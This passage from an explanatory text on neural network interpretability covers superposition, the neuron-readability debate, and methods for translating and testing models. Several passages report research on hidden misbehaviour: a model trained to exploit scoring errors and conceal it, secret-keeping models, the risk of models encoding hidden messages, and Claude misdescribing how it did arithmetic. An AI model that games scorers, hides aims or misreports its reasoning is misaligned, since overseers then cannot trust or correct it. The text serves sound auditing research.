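| Through neuron B | −0.57 | −0.45 |
| Through neuron C | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Total | about +0.2 | about −0.3 |

Neuron A is on the steep part of its curve for the applicant with missed payments. For the other applicant, it is near the bottom, where it barely responds, so the upward push through A shrinks by more than half and the downward pushes outweigh it. This reversal comes from all three neurons together and cannot be found in any one neuron's weights. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs that might combine similarly.

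The last cause is that **training optimizes for correct outputs**, not readable structure. In the example with m and d, a network with one neuron for missed payments and another for debt would produce the same outputs as the network with the sum and the difference. Both would have the same error, so reducing the error wouldn't favor the readable version. The arrangement can matter in other cases, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and works better with some arrangements than others. Training might then produce a fairly readable network even though readability wasn't a goal.

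### Three features in two neurons

A network can also represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose an animal network has to record whether a photograph shows wool, feathers or scales, each as 1 for present and 0 for absent, and has only two neurons to do it with. Their activations can be negative. The network gives each feature a direction, a pair of numbers that it adds to the two activations when the feature is present:

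| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Wool | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Feathers | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Scales | 0 | −1 |

The three directions can be drawn as arrows of length 1 from a single point, 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the first numbers, multiplying the second numbers, and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −1/2.

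If a photograph shows only wool, the readings are 1 for wool and −1/2 each for feathers and scales. A unit that sets negative values to zero turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the photograph shows both a sheep and a hen, the wool and feather directions add up to activations of 0 and 1. The readings for wool and feathers are then each 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, half the correct value, and the reading for scales is −1, which becomes 0. If all three features are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

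Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, then about 294 photographs in 10,000 show exactly one of them and only about 3 show two. The alternative is to give wool and feathers a neuron each and always report scales as absent. The table compares the average squared error of the two arrangements, added up over the three features:

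| Chance of each feature | Scales dropped | All three in two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

For rare features, sharing reduces the error more than sixtyfold, but for features that appear in half of all photographs, it is slightly worse than dropping one. Most of what a language model might need to represent is rare. Hardly any sentences mention platypuses, for example, and even fewer mention both platypuses and tax law. Larger layers also have more room for sharing, because a space of 1,000 dimensions can hold far more than 1,000 directions that are nearly perpendicular and so interfere very little with each other.

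Sharing makes single neurons hard to interpret. The second neuron in the example has an activation of 0.5 for both a sheep and a hen. A researcher who collected the photographs that activate it would find woolly animals and birds, and might look for a shared property that explains the response, but the neuron responds to both only because the network had to represent them somewhere. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

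This was the prevailing view of real networks in 2023. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to pull the mixed features apart.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, which requires some later part of the network to recover the car feature from the combination, but Cammarata now reports that no later part does this.

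Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the same model's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room forces unrelated features to share neurons, the small versions should have had more neurons like the one for wool and feathers. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is the most persuasive part of the essay because the two accounts predict different results. But the evidence comes from one family of image models, and a person still has to judge whether the things that activate a neuron belong together.

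The evidence for language models is newer. These models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately using neurons much like those in the loan network. The dispute is about the MLP neurons. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation, and each pole can have its own job. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

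In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference between that and Cammarata's 90%, but so may the way of counting. Cammarata included a figure mainly because early readers wanted one, and acknowledges that it depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron, for example, began by detecting "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and considers it much less worrying than arbitrary mixing. It seems less worrying because someone can reconstruct how the neuron changed, but an auditor who had labelled it "iy" would still not expect it to detect "do it yourself".

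Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" for a question about password-cracking software (the program John the Ripper) and for a question about the Gospels (the author of the fourth Gospel). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

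Researchers switched neurons off, or moved their outputs to other layers, to test three old objections to interpreting individual neurons. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a reader may not need to reinterpret it for each one. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A distributed representation can therefore still be readable, provided that each neuron's share of it makes sense.

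The 1% figure counts against superposition of the wool-and-feathers kind, because the second neuron in that example raises the readings for wool and feathers together whenever its activation is positive. But the figure doesn't show that each neuron contributes only one concept, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another and still be consistent with it.

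Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

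- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a description as loose as "American places" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that in rare cases has to do with tornadoes.

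*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers accept that concepts need not correspond to individual neurons, but they found that a model's computation can be described with as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In a subject-verb agreement task, about 100 neurons controlled the model's behavior.

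### How many neurons a reader would need

The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026). The group objects that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

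Cammarata could still be right, because 286,000 neurons could each have a single function, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim. But even if the claim is true, it would do little to help a human reader. At ten seconds per neuron, reading the ones that matter for a single token would take 33 days without a break, and a one-paragraph answer has perhaps a hundred tokens. Many of those neurons presumably matter very little to any particular question. An AI agent could read them much faster, but the person would then be relying on the agent's summary.

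In two mixture-of-experts models, the group also found that expert neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't checked whether this holds in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and warns that it may not.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the neuron descriptions come from. People want to look inside a model partly to predict what it will do in untested situations, so the descriptions should also hold for gibberish, for prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, and for patterns the model first encounters in the prompt. In the grass network, for example, a neuron wrongly labelled "sheep" would pass any test that used only photographs of sheep in meadows. The post also proposes that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

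### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

Even if all these doubts were unfounded and every MLP neuron got a short, accurate label, the labels wouldn't show how the neurons work together. In the loan network, that interaction determined the effect of debt.

Researchers use the word "circuit" for a group of connected parts that performs some task, but it isn't clear where one circuit ends and the next begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) once treated this as a detail to formalise later, but now considers it the main problem, as described in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*. If nobody can say which neurons belong to the circuit for judging borrowers' jobs, the bank's regulator doesn't know which labels to read.

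MLP neurons are also only part of a language model. Attention layers determine which earlier tokens affect the current one, and both kinds of layer add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. According to *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers MLP layers already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the residual stream.

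Single neurons can miss information that a model represents more broadly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the classifiers probably used information that no small set of neurons supplies, even if each neuron in the set is perfectly readable.

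For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was a complete account of a network's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. The team shifted partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change shows what the team considers urgent, but it is only weak evidence about whether a complete account is possible.

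## Methods for putting a network's knowledge into human terms

Researchers have translated one small network almost completely into school trigonometry. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 "modulo 113", meaning that it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Given 80 and 50, which add up to 130, it outputs 17. Several methods have produced only partial translations of large language models, so the small network is a useful standard for judging those translations.

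### A network that adds modulo 113

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, so its input did not show that 81 comes after 80.

The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on most unseen ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed switch from memorising to generalising "grokking".

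The rule in the finished network is easiest to picture with five dials, each with 113 marks around its edge. Each dial has its own multiplier: 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. To place a number on a dial, multiply it by the dial's multiplier and count that many marks round from the top. On dial 14, for example, 80 goes to mark 103, because 14 × 80 is 1,120, which leaves 103 after division by 113. The network then does the following:

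1. It represents each number's position on each dial by the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. It adds the two angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching one for sines.
3. It places every possible answer on each dial too, and scores it by the cosine of its angle from the combined position. The score is 1 if the two positions coincide and close to −1 if they are on opposite sides.
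4. It adds up each answer's scores and outputs the answer with the highest total.

As a formula, with k running over the five multipliers:

score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This table works through 80 + 50 and compares the right answer, 17, with a wrong one, 25:

| Multiplier | Mark for 80 | Mark for 50 | Combined mark | Score of 17 | Score of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 103 | 22 | 12 | 1 | 1.00 |
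| 35 | 88 | 55 | 30 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 83 | 66 | 36 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 92 | 1 | 93 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 1.40 |

On dial 14, the answer 25 is only one mark away from 17, so that dial can hardly tell them apart. On dial 35 they are almost opposite each other. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, with 2.59 each. (The totals here count all dials equally, whereas the network gives some more weight than others.)

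The trigonometry in step 2 is also correct. On dial 14, the angles for 80 and 50 are about 328 and 70 degrees, and 0.85 × 0.34 − (−0.53) × 0.94 is 0.79, which is the cosine of 38 degrees, the angle of mark 12.

Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network to test this reading, because correct answers alone couldn't confirm it. Any perfect adder conforms to the formula, including one that looks up all 12,769 sums in a list. Of the network's 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed formulas that each used only one dial. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the values from these formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any one dial from the outputs made the predictions much worse. Keeping only the five dials reduced the loss by 70%, so what the formula leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

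Once researchers had identified the rule, they could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. The dials formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but accuracy on unseen sums barely moved in that time because the memorised answers still outweighed the rule in the network's outputs. Training included weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and the rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Over the next few thousand passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. So for thousands of passes the network contained a general rule that testing its outputs would not have revealed.

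### Later readings of the same arithmetic

Other networks do the same sums slightly differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two designs that earlier researchers had distinguished. A "clock" network adds angles, as above. A "pizza" network adds the two positions as if they were arrows, which gives an arrow pointing halfway between them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Researchers were still revising their description of how networks do this simple task two years after the original translation.

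Multiplication modulo a prime number looked much harder to read, because the networks seemed to use nearly every possible dial. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had been using the wrong dials. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and two numbers can be multiplied by adding their places in this list. Since 2 is second and 6 is third, their product is fifth, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication agrees, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by place, they again found a few clean dials. The Othello network became readable in a similar way when researchers labelled discs by owner instead of colour.

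Nanda and colleagues' translation took a lot of manual work and relied on their already knowing what modular addition is. For larger networks, researchers use methods that need less manual work and less prior knowledge but translate less of what the network has learned.

### Rules and trees that imitate a network

Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s. Some methods turned each neuron's weights into an if-then rule. Others trained a decision tree, called a surrogate, to copy the network's outputs without using its weights. Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, took the second approach and ran the network on made-up examples wherever the tree needed more data.

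For the bank's sixteen-parameter network, a tree might ask one question, "Two or more missed payments?", and refer everyone who answers yes. This tree makes the same decisions as the network for both applicants in the earlier example. But the network gives only a 30% chance of default to someone with two missed payments, debts of 60% of income and ten years in the job, and a 56% chance to someone with one missed payment, the same debts and one year in the job. The tree's decision differs from the network's in both cases. Adding questions about debts and years in the job would fix this but make the tree longer.

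A surrogate works best for a model like this one, with a few inputs that already have meanings. For the grass network, the tree's questions would be about the brightness of individual pixels, and a reader would learn very little from them. Even a tree that matches the network's decision in every test may not describe how the network works inside.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a large collection of activations, usually from one layer, and produces a list of features, each with its own direction. Researchers developed the method for layers that represent more features than they have neurons.

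An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. A sparse one first converts the activations into strengths, one for each feature and none of them negative. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. In a common version, training minimises:

loss = (squared distance between the activations and the rebuilt ones) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

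The squared distance penalises the autoencoder for losing information. The sum of the strengths penalises it for using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty relative to the first.

The wool, feathers and scales of the previous section show why the penalty is necessary. A photograph with only wool produces activations of 0.87 and 0.5. The autoencoder can rebuild these exactly with a strength of 1 for wool and 0 for the others. But the three directions cancel out when added together, so strengths of 2 for wool and 1 each for feathers and scales also give a squared distance of zero. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which matches the photograph.

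The penalty also makes training underestimate strengths slightly. If λ is 0.1, a strength of 1 for wool gives a loss of 0.1, while a strength of 0.95 gives 0.0975, so training will set the strength below its true value of 1. Newer versions use penalties that reduce this effect.

Training provides directions without naming them. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or a language model has to name each direction by looking at the inputs where it is most active and noting what they share.

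In one experiment, researchers deliberately misaligned a model by training it to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that in earlier work, AI agents equipped with a sparse autoencoder could discover this hidden aim, but only when the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including documents about the scoring errors. The agents failed when the autoencoder's training data left those documents out. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may not have the right text to train it on.

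Researchers still work on the method despite the debate about whether single neurons are readable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new "turn-averaged" version.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tries to follow the steps for one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe roughly this procedure:

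1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the MLP layers output from what they receive. Its loss has the same two parts, but its penalty levels off for strong features.
2. Run the prompt through a copy of the model in which the transcoder's features replace the MLP neurons. Keep the attention patterns from the original model, and add a correction wherever the copy's results differ.
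3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight that connects them.
4. Remove the features that contribute little, then group and label the rest by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their contributions as arrows. Without the corrections in step 2, the largest copy of an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easy ones. Removing minor features typically makes a graph ten times smaller but loses 20% of the behaviour it explained. The smaller graph still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so people have to group them.

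*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the original model, the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model seems to have combined two separate facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

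Such clear cases are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose to publish examples that worked, and they fairly call these a biased sample.

Attention is one reason for the failures. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", an 18-layer model correctly completed the acronym NDAG. The graph traced the D, A and G to the right words but showed hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where the model's attention goes, which the 2025 method doesn't explain. Anthropic has since developed a way to trace attention as well.

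Researchers have also applied the approach beyond language. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1, a model that generates images. In six comparisons, the transcoders matched or slightly outperformed sparse autoencoders at balancing accuracy against the number of features.

### Asking a model for its facts

A language model can also put some of its knowledge into words itself, if someone asks it enough questions. The GPTKB project questions a model on a very large scale and stores the answers as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Merlion statue, designer, Lim Nang Seng".

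Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 list facts about him as triples, picked out the new names in the answers, asked the model about each of those, and continued for ten rounds. A program then merged relations that had nearly the same meaning. The process took 18 days, cost $14,136, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million things. In an automated check of 1,000 triples against the web, 75.5% were true, 19.5% were false, and the rest were only plausible.

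Extracting a model's knowledge into a database lets people search and count the results, which is the main advantage over ordinary questioning. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian subjects. It answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones, but the database has more than three times as many Canadian ones. When they asked how many individual people it knew, ChatGPT said it didn't "know" any, although the database lists 1.2 million. The database also contains tens of thousands of image file names, which the model had probably memorised from Wikipedia or a similar site.

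The program identified things by name alone, so it could confuse the city of Munich with the 2005 film. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) add a short description to each entry and use the context to decide which Munich is meant. The new database has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things. People judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples to be true, and an automated check of 1,000 gave 92.8%.

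The improvement in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. When the automated judge was given the triples without the descriptions, it rated only 80% of them true, not far above the earlier 75.5%. A statement about "Munich" is hard to verify without knowing which Munich it refers to. Human readers have the same difficulty, so the descriptions are still a real gain for them.

Such a database contains only the model's answers to the questions asked, so it probably leaves out a lot. Gekhman and colleagues found facts that models ranked correctly internally but never produced in 1,000 attempts. A triple might also be a guess the model made on the spot. The database holds single facts, but not the procedures the model uses to write or calculate. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) extends the approach to any language model and any topic, but it can't help the bank, whose model outputs only a probability.

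### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave the reader with a lot to interpret. Since at least 2024, researchers have been training language models to do this interpretation by describing another model's activations in ordinary sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about instructions the other model had received, whether a text was positive, and which words came just before or after the activations.

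They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never said it. Given activations from a prompt that didn't contain the word, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The oracles equalled or beat all other methods, including clever prompting, on three of the four kinds of task.

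Activation oracles' answers can be vague or made up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in four ways and found the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's stated confidence contains almost no information about whether its answer is right.

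Oracles also need training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the most interesting questions about a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem with natural language autoencoders, which consist of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises:

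loss = average squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt one

This is the first half of a sparse autoencoder's loss, with English text in place of the strengths. The researchers report that their text-based autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 for rebuilding activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of texts, then penalised large departures from that starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The activations rebuilt from these altered descriptions were nearly as good as those rebuilt from the originals, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

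The method has already helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In the experiment with the hidden aim, agents using this method could succeed even though none of the autoencoder's training data mentioned the scoring errors.

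The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description included a historical source that was not in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that unsupported details increased during ordinary training.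 They slowed the increase by having the second model predict a range of possible activations instead of just one.

Bazzani and Mossing also found an example of knowledge that a model couldn't express in its answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, English essays by writers with nine different native languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. It usually did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading an essay instead of the essay itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so this gap may narrow as models improve.

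Longer training didn't always make the descriptions more useful. The rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. A description can score well by repeating the text the model has just read, because this helps to rebuild the activation, but the repeated text is of little use to an auditor.

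### Networks built to be readable

The remaining approach is to change the network instead of translating an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

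For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as many parts of the network as they could without making it fail the task. The remaining network was about 16 times smaller than what remained of ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the matching mark, single or double. The mechanism has nine connections. One neuron is active on an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This description is close to a complete translation of the mechanism, and a programmer could write the same procedure.

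Another network had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 20 give only 0.1, the same as one among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. A surrogate tree trained only on short lists would have missed the error.

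Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one of similar ability. For a given size, making a network sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights are both easier to read and better at predicting, but the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model. Even the simple circuits each took about a day of a researcher's time. The researchers also acknowledge that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

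Follow-up work has made smaller parts of a network readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single nonzero weights in such networks can be explained, which was not the case in the ordinary network it tested.

The OpenAI team also tried to use sparse networks to read ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for double quotes to the one for single quotes and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary network became much more likely to output a single quote. In a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker.

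### What each method translates

| Method | What it translates | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Decisions | The whole model, but only from outside |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features | Usually one layer |
| Circuit tracing | A procedure | One prompt at a time |
| Fact database | Single facts | Whatever the model states when asked |
| Oracle or natural language autoencoder | The content of activations | A few tokens at a time |
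| Weight-sparse network | Procedures, potentially the whole model | Small networks trained for the purpose |

The modular addition network is the only example here of an ordinary network whose whole procedure people have translated into human terms. Every method that works on a large language model either leaves out the model's internals or explains only a small part of the model.

The methods also differ in whether they translate knowledge at all, if knowledge means what a system retains, as in the ISO/IEC definition. Activations are mostly information about the current input, so a description such as "the text concerns Korean history" reveals little about what the model learned in training. A description reveals more when it includes something that isn't in the text, such as the writer's native language, because the model must have used retained knowledge to infer it. Circuit tracing shows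 the model using retained knowledge, as when it supplied Texas for a prompt that mentioned only Dallas. A fact database contains retained knowledge directly, but only the part that fits into triples.

The bank's regulator could reasonably start with the oldest method, a surrogate tree. It covers all applicants and uses terms the regulator already knows, although it may be wrong about unusual applicants. The bank could also train a weight-sparse model, which takes a hundred times as much computation. That rules it out for a frontier language model, but a model that uses a few numbers about each applicant might still need very little computation.

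## Testing whether a translation is faithful to the model

An analyst at the bank examines the sixteen-parameter loan network and reports: "The network decides with neuron A. Predicted risk rises with missed payments and debts, and falls with years in the job." Anyone at the bank can read this report, but it leaves out neurons B and C, so it may not be faithful to the network.

### Four tests on a small network

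The analyst can test the report on the two applicants from earlier. The first has two missed payments and a 63% chance of default, while the second has no missed payments and a 24% chance. The bank refers anyone whose chance of default is above 50%.

- **Agreement with outputs** means that the translation leads to the same outputs as the model. With neurons B and C switched off, the network outputs 59% and 28%. Both decisions stay the same, so the report passes.
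- **Prediction of new behaviour** means that the translation is also right about inputs that played no part in producing it. The report implies that more debt raises anyone's risk. But more debt slightly lowers the second applicant's risk, so the report fails.
- **The effect of interventions** shows whether the part that the translation names does what the translation claims. The analyst runs the network on the first applicant but gives neuron A the activation it had for the second. The output falls to 32%, and the bank would no longer refer this applicant. The report passes.
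- **Completeness** is the share of the behaviour that the translation accounts for. The analyst leaves neuron A alone and gives B and C their activations for the second applicant. If A were the whole story, nothing would change, but the output falls from 63% to 53%. Before the final squeezing curve, A supplies about 76% of the difference between the two applicants.

Checking whether a translation agrees with the model's known outputs is the easiest test to run and, as with the grass network, the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs is a harder test, but only if someone thinks to include a case like the empty meadow.

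A translation is even less likely to pass an intervention test by luck, though these tests can mislead when researchers push activations far beyond their normal range. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by representing them as positions on circles, much like the dials of the modular addition network. The model also uses this part for months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 and converts 14 to February. Moving the positions on the circles changed the month the model named, which is good evidence that the model uses them. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete".

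### Rationale and justification

The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 calls agreement with outputs "behavioural accuracy". It also distinguishes two things an explanation can express. A rationale identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision. A justification only has to be "sufficient to choose a given decision", and assumes nothing about what affected the decision.

Suppose the bank writes to the first applicant: "We referred your application because you missed two payments and your debts exceed half your income." These facts are enough for a referral under the bank's old written rule, so the letter gives a justification. But it is a poor rationale for the network's decision, because the network would have output 59% even if the applicant had no debts, and the bank would still have referred the application. An applicant who believes the letter might pay off the debts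 and still be referred.

ISO/IEC counts both a justification and a rationale as explanations if people can understand them. That is sensible for someone who only wants to know whether the referral was defensible. But in the draft, explainability is also meant to help in "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons", and a justification can't ensure this. Behavioural accuracy can't either, because a justification and a rationale can lead to the same decision.

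Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a clear example. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, carries the 1, and then adds the tens. Circuit tracing instead found two routes running in parallel:

- One route worked with rough sizes and put the sum somewhere near 92.
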